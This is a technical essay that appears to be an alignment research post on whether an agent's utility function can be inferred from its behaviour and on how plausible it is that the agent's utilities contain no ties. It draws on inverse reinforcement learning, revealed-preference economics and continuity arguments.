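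Suppose a courier cares only about which of four inns they sleep at: the Anchor, the Bell, the Crown or the Dolphin. The courier enters town by the north gate or the south gate, and can go from either gate to the harbour or the market. The courier's policy is to go to the harbour from the north gate and to the market from the south gate. Under this policy, the courier goes from the harbour to the Anchor and from the market to the Bell.

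We can work out which values could make this policy optimal by reasoning backwards from the night. Each place is worth as much as the best inn the courier can still reach from it, and an optimal policy always moves to a place with the highest available value. The choice at the north gate therefore implies that the harbour is worth at least as much as the market. The choice at the south gate implies that the market is worth at least as much as the harbour, so the two are worth the same. Since an optimal policy ends at the best inn within reach, the harbour is worth the same as the Anchor, and the market is worth the same as the Bell. The Anchor and the Bell must therefore have the same value.

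One inconsistent choice implies only this one equality. The Crown could still be better than the two equal inns, and the Dolphin worse. To show that the courier is indifferent between all four, the observer would need more inconsistencies, such as one between the Bell and the Crown and another between the Crown and the Dolphin. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy is optimal only for constant values if and only if its inconsistencies link all the final states in a chain like this.

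They prove the other direction by grouping final states whose values the policy forces to be equal. The policy's preferences between groups cannot form a cycle, because a cycle would be another inconsistency and would merge the groups in it. Numbering the groups from worst to best therefore gives values for which the policy is optimal. If there is more than one group, these values are not constant.

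Wentworth and Lorell give an example of a policy that fits only constant values. The agent never moves, although it can reach every state from every other. It chooses state X over Y when it starts in X, and Y over X when it starts in Y. The same is true of every pair, so all the states must have the same value.

An observer who assumes no ties doesn't need a chain of equalities, but the assumption here must be that different final states have different values. A single inconsistency between two final states then excludes every utility function over final states. An observer who allowed ties would need at least 999 equalities to link 1,000 final states.

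A single run never contains such an inconsistency, because the agent is in only one place at a time. Any single run is consistent with the agent valuing the state where the run ended. To find an inconsistency, the observer needs to know the agent's policy or watch several runs from different starting points.

The theorem also requires that earlier steps carry no rewards. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if those steps can carry arbitrary rewards, every policy is optimal for some non-constant rewards, because one can reward each of the policy's moves by enough to outweigh everything that follows. This does not conflict with the table for the switch, because these rewards depend on the moves, and a function over environment states cannot reward toggling itself. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to an electric field, which can have any shape if charges can be placed anywhere but must obey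 strict constraints in a vacuum.

Different paths must also be able to lead to the same state. One commenter under the post imagines an agent that goes to Prize Room A from the front door and to Prize Room B from the side door. If the state records how the agent came in, Room A reached from the front is a different state from Room A reached from the side. A bonus of 3 for having gone straight ahead can then make both choices optimal. Another commenter notes that if the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths meet, any path can be explained as the way to reach its end state.

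### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Real agents make mistakes, and Wentworth and Lorell note that their theorem extends to them if a small difference replaces each equality. Suppose that, wherever the courier starts, the policy leads to an inn worth at most ε less than the best one within reach. From the north gate, the courier ends at the Anchor but could have reached the Bell, so the Bell is worth at most ε more than the Anchor. From the south gate, the courier ends at the Bell but could have reached the Anchor, so the Anchor is worth at most ε more than the Bell. The two inns therefore differ in value by at most ε.

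These differences add up along a chain, so three inconsistencies that link the four inns show only that the best and worst inns differ in utility by at most 3ε. For n final states, the bound is (n − 1)ε.

Assuming no ties is then no longer enough. If the Anchor is worth 0.500 and the Bell 0.501, a courier whose choices are within 0.01 of optimal may go to either. To rule out utility over final states from a single inconsistency, the observer has to assume that the utilities of any two final states differ by more than ε. This can be a strong assumption. If 1,001 final states have utilities between 0 and 1, at least two of them are no more than 0.001 apart, so the agent's errors would have to be smaller than that.

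Repeated mistakes constrain the utility function more when their losses add up. In the switch example with γ = 0.9, suppose that up and down differ in value by d. Starting from the better state, an agent that always toggles loses about 5.26d compared with one that stays. If the agent is within ε of optimal, d can be at most about 0.19ε. A minimum gap larger than that would rule out time-independent utility over the switch.

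### Knowing every optimal policy

An observer who knew the agent's full set of optimal policies, as one commenter suggested under *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, would not need to assume anything about ties. In the lamp example, the observer could tell from this set whether the agent has strict and opposite preferences when calm and when agitated.

The switch example shows why knowing the full set of optimal policies is more useful than knowing just one. If always toggling is the only optimal policy, then doing nothing is strictly worse from both positions. The agent would have to strictly prefer both down to up and up to down, which is impossible under any utility function over the switch's positions, including a constant one.

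Even the full set cannot rule out a utility function over whole histories, because the policy is the only optimal one for the function described earlier, which rewards whatever the policy does after each possible past.

An agent may also make opposite choices in two internal states because its beliefs differ between them. For example, someone who always wants to stay dry without carrying more than they need will take an umbrella when they expect rain and leave it at home when they expect sun. Opposite choices therefore count against environment-based utility only if the agent expects the same actions to have the same results in both internal states.

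This is hard to arrange in Xu and Hubinger's model, where beliefs are part of the agent's internal state. When they translate a partially observable Markov decision process into their model, the internal states are the agent's possible beliefs about the environment. Any two of such an agent's internal states involve different beliefs, so the observer can never compare two that differ only in mood. Wentworth and Lorell avoid the problem by assuming that the agent always knows the current state. They say their proof would fail if the agent were uncertain about the state, because assigning values to earlier states would no longer make sense.

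The agent's options must also be the same in both cases. If the road from the south gate to the harbour were closed, the courier would have to go to the market, and that would not show which place was better. Later options must be the same too. If the courier could reach the Crown from the market only after entering by the south gate, the market would be worth more to a courier who came that way, and the two choices might not conflict.

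Strictly speaking, no agent ever faces the same options twice. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* makes this point about a traveller who pays for a round trip from San Francisco. When they return, they are slightly older, have new memories and may be sunburned, and the sun has moved. People normally ignore such details, so someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, even though accepting the second offer leaves them with both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. Ngo notes that coherence theorems allow an agent to care a great deal about details like this.

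An observer who assumes that there are no ties must first decide which differences between environment states the agent might care about. Suppose an agent repeatedly toggles a switch. Each toggle wears the switch slightly, so if the observer counts every small difference as a different state, the switch never returns to an earlier state. A time-independent utility function can then give each new state whatever value a time-dependent function would have given it, so one run of toggling rules nothing out. If the observer groups together all the states in which the switch is up, toggling can rule out time-independent functions, but only if the observer assumes that the agent is indifferent between the states in each group. The observer must therefore allow ties within groups while assuming that there are none between them.

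## Recovering the preference order and the utilities

The no-ties assumption helps an observer infer what an agent's utility function is about. If the agent makes enough choices, the observer can also use the assumption to recover its whole preference order. The assumption helps much less with recovering the utilities themselves.

### One choice from every menu

A menu is a set of options from which the agent must pick one. Suppose an observer sees the agent pick exactly one option from every possible menu, and removing options the agent didn't pick never changes its pick. According to a classical result in choice theory, exactly one strict total order then explains all the picks.

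We say that x ranks above y if the agent picks x from the menu {x, y}. To show that this ranking is transitive, suppose that x ranks above y and y above z. The agent can't pick y from {x, y, z}, because it would then still pick y with z removed, but it picks x from {x, y}. It can't pick z either, because it would then still pick z with x removed, but it picks y from {y, z}. It must therefore pick x, and it still picks x with y removed, so x ranks above z. The agent's pick from a larger menu is always the highest-ranked option, because it would also pick that option from every pair in the menu that contains it. No other strict order fits the agent's choices, because its choice from each pair fixes how that pair is ranked.

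An agent that maximises a utility function without ties always meets the condition, because the best option in a menu is unique and stays best when others are removed. An agent with ties may break them differently in different menus, so the condition can fail. Even if the condition holds, any neighbours in the strict order could be tied, as in the example of coffee, tea and water. With eight options there are seven pairs of neighbours, so 2⁷ = 128 total preorders fit the complete set of choices, and the no-ties assumption reduces them to one.

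Few observers see every menu, however. Suppose an agent chooses whether a lamp is on or off on each of three evenings, and cares about the lamp's whole history. There are eight possible histories and 8! = 40,320 strict orders over them. If the agent can bring about any of the eight, a single run shows only which history is best, leaving 7! = 5,040 possible orders. An observer who could ask the agent to compare pairs would need at least 16 comparisons in the worst case to find the whole order, because 15 yes-or-no answers have only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations, fewer than the number of orders.

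Even the agent's whole policy does not determine the preference order. The policy covers seven situations: one on the first evening, two on the second and four on the third. Each choice shows which of two continuations contains the better history. There are 128 possible patterns of seven choices, and each is consistent with the same number of orders, so 40,320 / 128 = 315 of the 40,320 possible orders remain.

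Assuming that utility is a sum of one value for each evening reduces the number of possible orders much further, to 96. The best history then shows whether the agent prefers light or darkness on each evening, which leaves 12 orders. These differ in how the evenings rank in importance, and in whether the most important evening outweighs the other two together. The rest of the policy adds no information about the order, because the agent can have what it wants on one evening without giving up anything on another. To learn which evening matters most to an agent that likes light, the observer could supply a battery that lasts only one evening.

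### From a ranking to utilities

Even a complete preference order over trajectories doesn't determine how much more the agent values one trajectory than another. Suppose a lamp can be dark, dim or bright, and the agent prefers bright to dim and dim to dark. Utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1 fit this ranking without ties, and so do utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1. If a faulty switch leaves the lamp bright or dark with equal probability, using it has an expected utility of 0.5 under either set. An agent with the first set would rather use the switch than have a dim lamp for certain, while an agent with the second would rather have the dim lamp. Choices between certain outcomes can't reveal which set the agent has.

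An observer can recover utilities from an agent's choices between gambles, even without the ties that decision theorists use to measure utility. The observer assigns utility 0 to dark and 1 to bright, then offers the agent a choice between a dim lamp and a gamble that gives bright with probability 0.5 and dark otherwise. If the agent takes the dim lamp, the utility of dim is at least 0.5, and the observer can next try a gamble that gives bright with probability 0.75. Each answer halves the range of possible utilities, so ten answers locate the utility of dim to within 0.001.

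Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study a similar problem for agents that act over several steps. They split the agent's preferences into a reward function, which describes its task, and an increasing utility function over total reward, which describes its attitude to risk. They prove that the utility function has no effect on which policies are optimal in an environment without chance, so an observer can't learn it from behaviour there. In an environment with chance, a single policy usually fits a range of attitudes to risk, even if the observer already knows the reward function. Two attitudes that fit equally well can lead to different behaviour in other environments. Watching the agent in several environments reduces the problem, because each one offers it different gambles.

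The missing information can matter even if we only want to know how the agent should act. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines how to infer a reward function from people's comparisons of short trajectory segments. The usual model assumes that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues prove that, even if people follow this model without mistakes, unlimited comparisons can fail to determine the optimal policy.

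In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action is equally likely to lead to a win or to a loss of 10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action has an expected reward of 0.5 and is optimal. If a win is worth 9, its expected reward is −0.5 and the safe action is optimal. In both cases, people rank winning first, the safe result second and losing last. The example has no ties, so assuming there are none does not help tell the two cases apart.

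A second example contains ties but no randomness. Suppose an agent can finish a task at once for a reward of −4, or in two steps with equal rewards, and people compare only single steps. The two steps tie with each other and beat finishing at once whether each is worth −1 or −3. But the two-step route totals −2 in the first case and −6 in the second, so it is the better choice only in the first. Breaking the tie by making one of the two steps slightly worse would not solve this problem. People would have to compare whole routes to show which is better.

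Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to optimal. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind do determine the optimal policies. In the gambling example, if a win is worth 11, people would rank both results of the risky action equally and above the safe result, because taking the risk was the right decision however it turned out. Such comparisons must contain ties, since all optimal segments have zero regret. In a simulated delivery task, this model also predicted people's comparisons better than the usual one.

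### What economists assume instead

The objection from indifference also arises in economics, where a constant utility function is consistent with every shopping history. Economists usually exclude constant functions by assuming that shoppers always want more, or at least that for any basket there is a slightly different one they would prefer.

Under this assumption, a shopper who buys one basket when another was cheaper must strictly prefer the first, because they could have bought the cheaper basket and spent the change on more goods. Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and the shopper buys one apple and two loaves for $5. Two apples and one loaf would have cost $4, so the shopper prefers Monday's basket. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two apples and one loaf for $5. Monday's basket would now have cost $4, so the shopper prefers Tuesday's. A shopper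 who always wants more cannot have both preferences.

Afriat's theorem (1967) generalises the example. A shopper who always wants more could have made a finite set of purchases by maximising some utility function if and only if the preferences those purchases reveal contain no such cycle. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) call this the main result in the revealed preference literature, which they point out mostly tests whether choices are consistent and does not try to recover the utility function.

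Assuming that a shopper prefers more goods to fewer rules out some ties, but not all. Two apples and two loaves must be better than one of each, but the shopper may still be indifferent between an extra apple and an extra loaf. Economists could not rule out every tie if goods are divisible and utility is continuous. The shopper can go from a small basket to a large one by adding apples first or loaves first, and both routes pass through every level of utility in between, so different baskets must share the same utility. Assuming that more is better also requires knowing what counts as an improvement, which an observer may not know. Someone watching an agent switch a lamp on and off does not know in advance whether more light is better.

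Knowing the direction of an agent's preferences also helps when data are finite. Chambers and colleagues show that an observer can keep choosing utility functions that fit more and more choices and never approach the true one, even if it is the only one of its kind that represents the agent's preferences. Decision theorists often treat that uniqueness as enough to make a utility function recoverable. The positive results concern bets whose payoffs depend on events, such as $10 if it rains and $2 if it does not. If the agent prefers any bet that pays more whatever happens, an observer can closely approximate its preferences from a large enough set of choices between pairs of bets. For many standard theories of choice, the observer can also approximate the utility function and, in some of them, the agent's beliefs about how likely the events are.

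If we know that an agent prefers more money to less, the utility of $50 must lie between the utilities of $40 and $60, so testing neighbouring sums narrows it down. The no-ties assumption implies only that the utility of $50 differs from the other two, so it could still be far above or below both.

Some of this work also uses a condition called local strictness, which comes closer to a ban on ties. It requires that whenever an option x is at least as good as an option y, there are options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y respectively, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. An agent that is indifferent between all options violates it. A shopper who is indifferent between an extra apple and an extra loaf can satisfy it, because slightly more apple would break the tie.

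### Choosing a reward function by its margin

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere. To choose among them, Ng and Russell measure how much better the observed action is than the next best one in each state, and pick a function that maximises the sum of these margins. They limit the size of the rewards, since otherwise doubling every reward would double the margins, and they add a penalty that favours small rewards.

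The zero function has a margin of 0, so this method does not choose it when some other function gives the observed policy a positive margin. A positive margin in every state means the observed policy is the only optimal one, so the method searches for a function that satisfies something like the best-outcome version of the no-ties assumption.

Maximizing the margin does not prevent other ties, and can create them. Suppose an agent picks coffee when it could have had tea or water, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. Without the penalty, the margin is greatest when coffee is worth 1 and tea and water are both worth −1. The method returns a tie between tea and water, although the agent never compared them. The result is just one convenient choice among the reward functions that fit, and the size of the margin is not evidence of how strongly the agent prefers coffee.

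### Classes of indistinguishable reward functions

An observer can work out which functions no amount of data could distinguish, instead of choosing one function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each kind of data as a mapping from reward functions to what an observer with unlimited data would see. Two reward functions belong to the same class if they lead to the same data. For example, utilities of (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) for coffee, tea and water are in the same class if the observer sees only the agent's favourite drink, but in different classes if the observer sees the full ranking. One kind of data is at least as informative as another if any two reward functions in the same class under the first are also in the same class under the second.

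Skalse and colleagues describe a class of reward functions by the changes that keep a function in the class. One is multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory that never ends, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ is the same for every possible starting state, every trajectory's total changes by the same amount, so the ranking of trajectories does not change.

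The table gives the main results for a single known environment. It leaves out rewards for impossible steps, which cannot be inferred from any of these kinds of data.

| Unlimited data | Reward functions in doubt | Effect of assuming no ties |
|---|---|---|
| One optimal policy, with ties broken in an unknown way | All for which the policy is optimal, including zero | Removes those with a second optimal action in some state |
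| A policy that sometimes takes each optimal action | All with the same optimal actions in every state | None, if the assumption concerns only optimal actions |
| The ranking of all trajectories from the starting states | All with the same ranking, including rescaled and shaped versions | None |
| The ranking of all gambles over those trajectories | Only rescaled and shaped versions | None |

In the first row, the data do not divide reward functions into classes. The zero function fits every policy, so it would have to share a class with every other function, even though some of those functions have no optimal policy in common with each other. If each state has exactly one optimal action, each reward function has exactly one optimal policy, and the data do divide the functions into classes. In a world without chance, the type-relative version of the no-ties assumption guarantees a single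 optimal action in each state, because rewards here may depend on the action. In a world with chance, this must be assumed separately, because gambles can still tie.

The assumption removes surprisingly little, however. In a world without chance, let V(s) be the highest discounted total the agent can get from state s. A reward function makes the observed policy optimal exactly when the reward for taking action a in state s and moving to s′ is

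r(s, a) = V(s) − γV(s′) − d(s, a)

where the shortfall d(s, a) is 0 for the observed action and at least 0 for every other. The values V can be any numbers. With three states and two actions, for example, the observer can choose three values and three shortfalls freely, as long as the shortfalls are not negative. Assuming a unique optimal action only changes "not negative" to "positive". It removes the edge of the set, where the zero function lies, and leaves all of the interior.

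This also explains why the assumption was so effective in the switch example, where the observer considered only time-independent functions of the switch's position. All of those that fitted constant toggling lay on the edge. Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that Ng and Russell also let rewards depend only on the state. Skalse and colleagues let rewards depend on the state, the action and the next state, which allows functions without ties.

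The data in the second row of the table are equivalent to knowing every optimal policy, so the observer does not need to assume anything about ties for the best trajectory. A stronger version of the assumption, which also rules out ties between worse trajectories, would remove some functions from the class but still leave infinitely many. If the observer sees only the trajectories that an optimal policy produces, rewards in states the agent never visits are even less constrained, because they only have to avoid making it worthwhile for the agent to go there.

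The same is true of rankings. A complete ranking of trajectories includes any ties, so all the reward functions in a class agree about them, and the no-ties assumption either keeps the whole class or removes all of it. Skalse and colleagues do not fully describe the classes for rankings of whole trajectories, but they show that in some worlds these contain more than the rescaled and shaped versions. They prove that the classes for rankings of gambles contain only those versions. They also find that comparisons with a certain kind of random error can reveal more than perfect ones, because the error rate depends on the difference in utility.

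A tie can sometimes make the utilities recoverable. If the observer can compare fragments of trajectories of different lengths, the comparisons may reveal the ratio between two rewards. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a world with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, taking the second action once gives 1.9, the same as taking the first action twice. An observer who sees this tie knows that the second reward is exactly 1.9 times the first, which determines the whole reward function except for its scale. If the second action's reward were 1.8, the same comparison would show only that the ratio was below 1.9, and the observer would need to compare longer fragments to narrow it further.

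## Judging how likely ties are: complex and simple utility functions

A commenter on *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* proposed the no-ties assumption, guessing that it is plausible for a complex utility function over a fairly small domain, such as actions or observations, and probably false for a simple one over world states. Counting states and values gives this guess some support.

### Counting states and values

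If 100 yes-or-no features describe the world completely, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, possible world states. If an agent cares only about the number of paperclips, and that number can be anything from zero to a million, its utility function has 1,000,001 values. On average, about 10²⁴ states share each value.

Now take a complex function over a much smaller domain. An agent with ten actions that acts for five steps can produce 100,000 sequences of actions. Suppose its utility function gives each sequence a random 32-bit number, which can take about 4.29 billion values. The function is complex because its shortest description is generally a list of all 100,000 numbers. The sequences form about 5 billion pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 4.29 billion chance of a tie, so the expected number of tied pairs is about 1.16. The chance of no ties is about e^(−1.16), or 31%. With random 64-bit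 numbers, the chance of any tie is less than one in 3 billion.

Both examples fit the guess, but they differ in domain size and the number of available values as well as in complexity. To see the effect of complexity, we have to vary it while holding the other two fixed.

### Simple functions without ties, and complex functions with many

Suppose an agent's utility for a world state is the binary number formed by its 100 features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each feature then matters more than all the later ones combined. This function is about as simple as the paperclip count, but it gives each of the 1.27 × 10³⁰ states a different utility.

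A complex utility function can still have very many ties. For example, a function could assign each state a utility of 0 or 1 by coin toss. Describing this function fully would take about 10³⁰ bits, but it has only two values, and about half of all states tie at each.

| | Few distinct values | A different value for every state |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Number of paperclips | Features read as a binary number |
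| Complex | A coin toss for each state | A long random number for each state |

A utility function has no ties between trajectories only if it gives each trajectory a different value. Its complexity matters only as a rough sign of whether it does.

A result about yes-or-no functions shows how rough it is. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) measures the complexity of such a function by the number of connectives ("and", "or") in the shortest formula for it. The paper proves that a function of n features that answers "yes" for t states needs fewer than 2 × n × t connectives, because the formula can list the t states one by one. If most answers are "yes", it can list the exceptions instead. With 100 features, a function that singles out three states needs fewer than 600 connectives.

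Nearly constant functions are therefore always simple. If a yes-or-no function of 100 features needs a million connectives, each answer must apply to more than 5,000 states. An observer who worries about indifference can thus rule out a constant function if the function is complex, though a complex function may still have only two values. Some simple functions are also far from constant. For example, the function that is "yes" exactly when the first feature is present needs no connectives and divides the states in half.

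How often ties matter also depends on the agent's options. Most everyday choices, such as what colour to paint a wall, don't change the number of paperclips, so an agent that cares only about paperclips may often face ties. If the paperclip counts were spread evenly over the states, two states picked at random would tie only about once in a million times, but agents rarely choose between random states.

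### How small is the domain of actions or observations?

The agent with ten actions had only 100,000 sequences to rank because it acted for five steps. Over 20 steps it can produce 10²⁰ sequences. A 64-bit number can take only about 1.84 × 10¹⁹ different values, so any utility function with 64-bit values must have ties.

If the utilities are random, ties become likely much sooner. Over ten steps there are 10¹⁰ sequences and about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so the expected number of tied pairs is 2.7. In general, ties become likely once the number of sequences reaches roughly the square root of the number of possible utility values. For an agent with ten actions, each additional step therefore requires two more decimal digits of utility to keep ties unlikely.

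A tie for the best sequence is much less likely than a tie somewhere in the ranking. Over ten steps, the chance that two sequences tie for best is less than one in 3 billion, although there are probably ties further down. Over 20 steps, the chance of a tie for best rises to about 98%, because each value belongs to more than five sequences on average. An observer who only needs to assume that no sequences tie for best can therefore do so over more steps, but not indefinitely.

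Observations can form an even larger domain. With 24-bit colour, the paperclip maximizer's 1080 by 1920 monitor can show 2 to the power of about 50 million images, far more than the number of world states in the example with 100 features. This domain may be limited compared with all the ways the universe could be, but a function over it still needs values about 50 million bits long to avoid ties.

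Xu and Hubinger also describe simple utility functions over actions and observations, and these have many ties. Over 20 steps, twitch-bot can produce 1,048,576 sequences of actions. The half that begin with a twitch each have a total utility of 1, and the rest have a total utility of 0. A video game agent that values only the score it sees is indifferent between screens that show the same score.

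The guess leaves out complex functions over world states, which may be the best description of what many people care about. Such a function could take a vast number of values and still tie every world state with another. If a person's utility ignores one yes-or-no detail of the world, such as whether a certain grain of sand on a distant planet is upside down, every world state ties with the state that differs only in that detail.

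### Why random utilities almost never tie

Xu and Hubinger set ties aside because they have "measure 0", a reason that doesn't depend on complexity. In the world that consists of a single switch, let u be the value of up and d the value of down. Each pair of values is a point in a plane, and the two positions tie only on the line u = d, which has no area. If a point is picked at random from a distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over the plane, the chance that it lands on the line is zero.

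The same is true for any finite number of outcomes. Each pair of outcomes ties only on a flat slice of the space of possible utilities, and finitely many such slices have zero total volume. This result requires a distribution that is continuous over all the utilities together. Suppose we draw one number at random between 0 and 1 and assign it to both positions of the switch. Each position's utility then has a continuous distribution, but the two always tie.

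Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, apply this argument to agents that act over time. They consider worlds with finitely many states, a fixed reward for each state, and policies that always take the same action in the same state. For each policy, they work out its visit distribution, which lists how often the agent can expect to be in each state, with later visits discounted. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum:

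V = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + fₙrₙ

where fᵢ is the discounted number of visits to state i and rᵢ is the reward there. Two policies with visit distributions f and g tie only if (f₁ − g₁)r₁ + … + (fₙ − gₙ)rₙ = 0. Unless f and g are identical, this again describes a flat slice with no volume. There are only finitely many policies of this kind, so under any continuous distribution of rewards, the probability that two different visit distributions tie for best is zero.

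*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that, for any given discount factor, almost every reward function has a unique optimal visit distribution at each state.

This result supports the best-outcome version of the no-ties assumption, although several policies may still lead to the same visits. It does not rule out ties between trajectories, even when the rewards are random. For example, with a discount factor of about 0.618, a lamp lit only on the first evening has the same discounted number of lit evenings as one lit only on the next two. The discounted number of dark evenings is also the same, so the two trajectories tie whatever values are randomly drawn for light and darkness.

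The result also shows a difficulty in using "measure 0" to interpret behaviour. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution dominated if no reward function makes it the only optimal one. One of their examples is an agent that alternates between two states when it could stay in either, as the agent that always toggles the switch does. Such behaviour is optimal only if there is a tie, so under a continuous distribution of rewards, the probability that it is optimal is also zero.

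An observer who sees constant toggling therefore can't reject a tie just because ties were unlikely beforehand. If the agent's utility function over the switch is time-independent, the toggling was equally unlikely beforehand, and only a tie can explain it. The observer has to compare this explanation with others, such as that the agent likes toggling. The comparison depends on the prior probability of a constant utility function, which is zero under a continuous distribution.

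### Priors that favour simple functions

Xu and Hubinger recommend a different distribution, a simplicity prior, for guessing an agent's utility type. A prior is the probability an observer gives each hypothesis before seeing evidence, and a simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

For example, the probability of a utility function might halve with each extra bit in its shortest description. If "zero everywhere" takes ten bits to describe, it gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. This weight is small but not zero, and few other functions get more. A function that gives every state its own random number gets almost no weight because its description is so long.

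The conflict with "measure 0" is quite general. One can list all finite descriptions, so a simplicity prior of this kind divides all its probability among the functions they describe. A continuous distribution gives each of those functions a probability of zero, including the paperclip count, twitch-bot's utility function and the constant function. An observer therefore can't use a continuous distribution to dismiss ties and then switch to a simplicity prior to guess the type.

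Under a simplicity prior, the probability of ties depends on the language used to describe utility functions. If the language has a short expression for "read the features as a binary number", a tie-free function gets a fair amount of probability. In a language built from "and" and "or", every function outputs only yes or no, so all functions over more than two states have ties.

Neural networks provide an example of such a prior. Mingard and colleagues study the perceptron, a simple network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. With seven yes-or-no inputs, there are 128 possible states. They prove that if the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of states that get a "yes" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. Only one function outputs "no" for every state, so its probability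 is 1/128. If all 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions were equally likely, its probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

Mingard and colleagues prove that the preference for lopsided functions grows stronger as one adds layers of a common type, at least for very wide networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tests a related claim using 100 million random settings of a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. All the functions that came up with high probability were simple, although there are exponentially more complex functions than simple ones. Counting functions can therefore be a very misleading way to judge which ones are likely.

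This could matter for trained agents, since Xu and Hubinger expect an agent's utility type to depend partly on which solutions its training process favours. Mingard and colleagues argue that random networks are a guide to what trained networks learn, as long as training approximates Bayesian inference. But their networks label inputs rather than pursue goals, so we can't infer from their results how many ties a trained agent's utility function would have.

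The perceptron also shows that ties can depend on which quantity an agent uses as its utility. It computes a weighted sum, then outputs yes or no based on that sum. If the weights come from a continuous distribution, all 128 sums are almost certainly different, for the same reason that random rewards rarely tie. An agent that used the sum as its utility would then have no ties between states, while one that used the yes-or-no output would have at most two levels of utility.

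### Continuous states

So far the domains have been finite. If states vary continuously, ties can be unavoidable however complex the utility function is.

Suppose the state of a room consists of its temperature and humidity, and a small enough change in either makes only a small change in utility. Then any circle on a chart of temperature against humidity has two opposite points that tie. To see why, let D be the utility at one end of a diameter minus the utility at the other. Rotating the diameter by half a turn swaps the ends, so the difference becomes −D. Since the difference changes continuously during the rotation, it must be zero at some angle, and the two ends tie there.

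This proves that every circle of states contains a tie, however small the circle. Any region with two or more dimensions contains circles, so every continuous utility function over such a region has ties.

In one dimension, a continuous utility function has no ties only if it always rises or always falls. For example, someone who always prefers a warmer room has no ties between temperatures, but someone who likes 21 °C best has ties, because a slightly cooler room has the same utility as some slightly warmer one.

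Measuring a quantity at more than one time adds dimensions to the utility function's domain. The temperatures of a room on two successive days form a pair of numbers, so a continuous utility function over both days must have ties. The same is true for a robot that cares only about the angle of its steering wheel at two moments. The no-ties assumption therefore fails even for a very simple domain of actions, just as it does for world states.

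The argument about random utilities does not contradict this. If we choose two points on the circle and then draw a continuous utility function at random, the two points will usually have different utilities. But there are infinitely many pairs of opposite points, and whichever function we draw, the points in at least one pair will have the same utility.

A continuous utility function can still have a unique best state. If utility falls with distance from an ideal point on the chart, all the states on any circle around that point tie with each other, but none ties with the point itself. If several states tie for best, we can make one of them the unique best by subtracting from every other state's utility an arbitrarily small multiple of its distance from that one. No continuous change can remove all the ties among lower-utility states.

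### Strict orders without a utility function

An agent can avoid ties between continuous states if its preferences are not continuous. Suppose it always prefers the warmer of two rooms and compares humidity only when their temperatures are exactly the same. This is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words in a similar way, by the first letter and then by the second. If two rooms differ in temperature or humidity, the agent strictly prefers one of them.

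Yet no real-valued utility function represents this order, as Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Suppose one did. At each temperature, the most humid room would have a higher utility than the driest, with an interval of numbers between the two. Intervals for different temperatures could not overlap, because every room at the higher temperature is better than every room at the lower one. Each interval contains a fraction, so each temperature would have its own fraction. Since all fractions can be put in a list, the temperatures could be listed too, which is impossible for a continuous range.

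In finite domains, a strict total order amounts to giving every trajectory a different utility. The binary number in the earlier example is a utility function for a lexicographic order over 100 features. In continuous domains, an agent with a strict total order may have no real-valued utility function.

Some strict orders over continuous states do have a utility function, but it has to be discontinuous. For example, if a room's temperature and humidity are written as decimals between 0 and 1, its utility can be the decimal formed by taking digits from each in turn, starting with temperature. Different rooms get different utilities as long as we always write 0.5 and not 0.4999…. With humidity at 0, a temperature of 0.5 gives a utility of 0.5, while temperatures just below 0.5 give at most about 0.41. An agent with this utility function would care far more about a tiny change in temperature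 at that point than at most others.

The lexicographic order can also have a utility function if we allow other kinds of numbers. Rizza constructs utility functions for such orders using non-Archimedean number systems, which can contain infinitely small quantities. For example, if ε is infinitely small, temperature + ε × humidity ranks the rooms correctly, because no difference in humidity can make up for a difference in temperature.

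Priorities of this kind can produce ties when chance is involved. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) describes an agent that treats certain events as an unacceptable risk. The agent maximises expected utility if there is no chance of such an event, and otherwise considers only the event's probability. It may strictly prefer a good lunch to a bad one and still be indifferent between them if each comes with a 1% chance of an explosion.

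No reward function can express these preferences, but Colaço Carr and colleagues show that the agent can still have optimal policies. So an observer who sees an agent act optimally by its own standards can't conclude that it is maximising expected utility, whether or not the utility function has ties.

### Differences too small to matter

If an agent makes mistakes, an observer needs the utilities to differ by more than the agent's margin of error. With random utilities, some differences usually become too small for this long before any two utilities are exactly equal.

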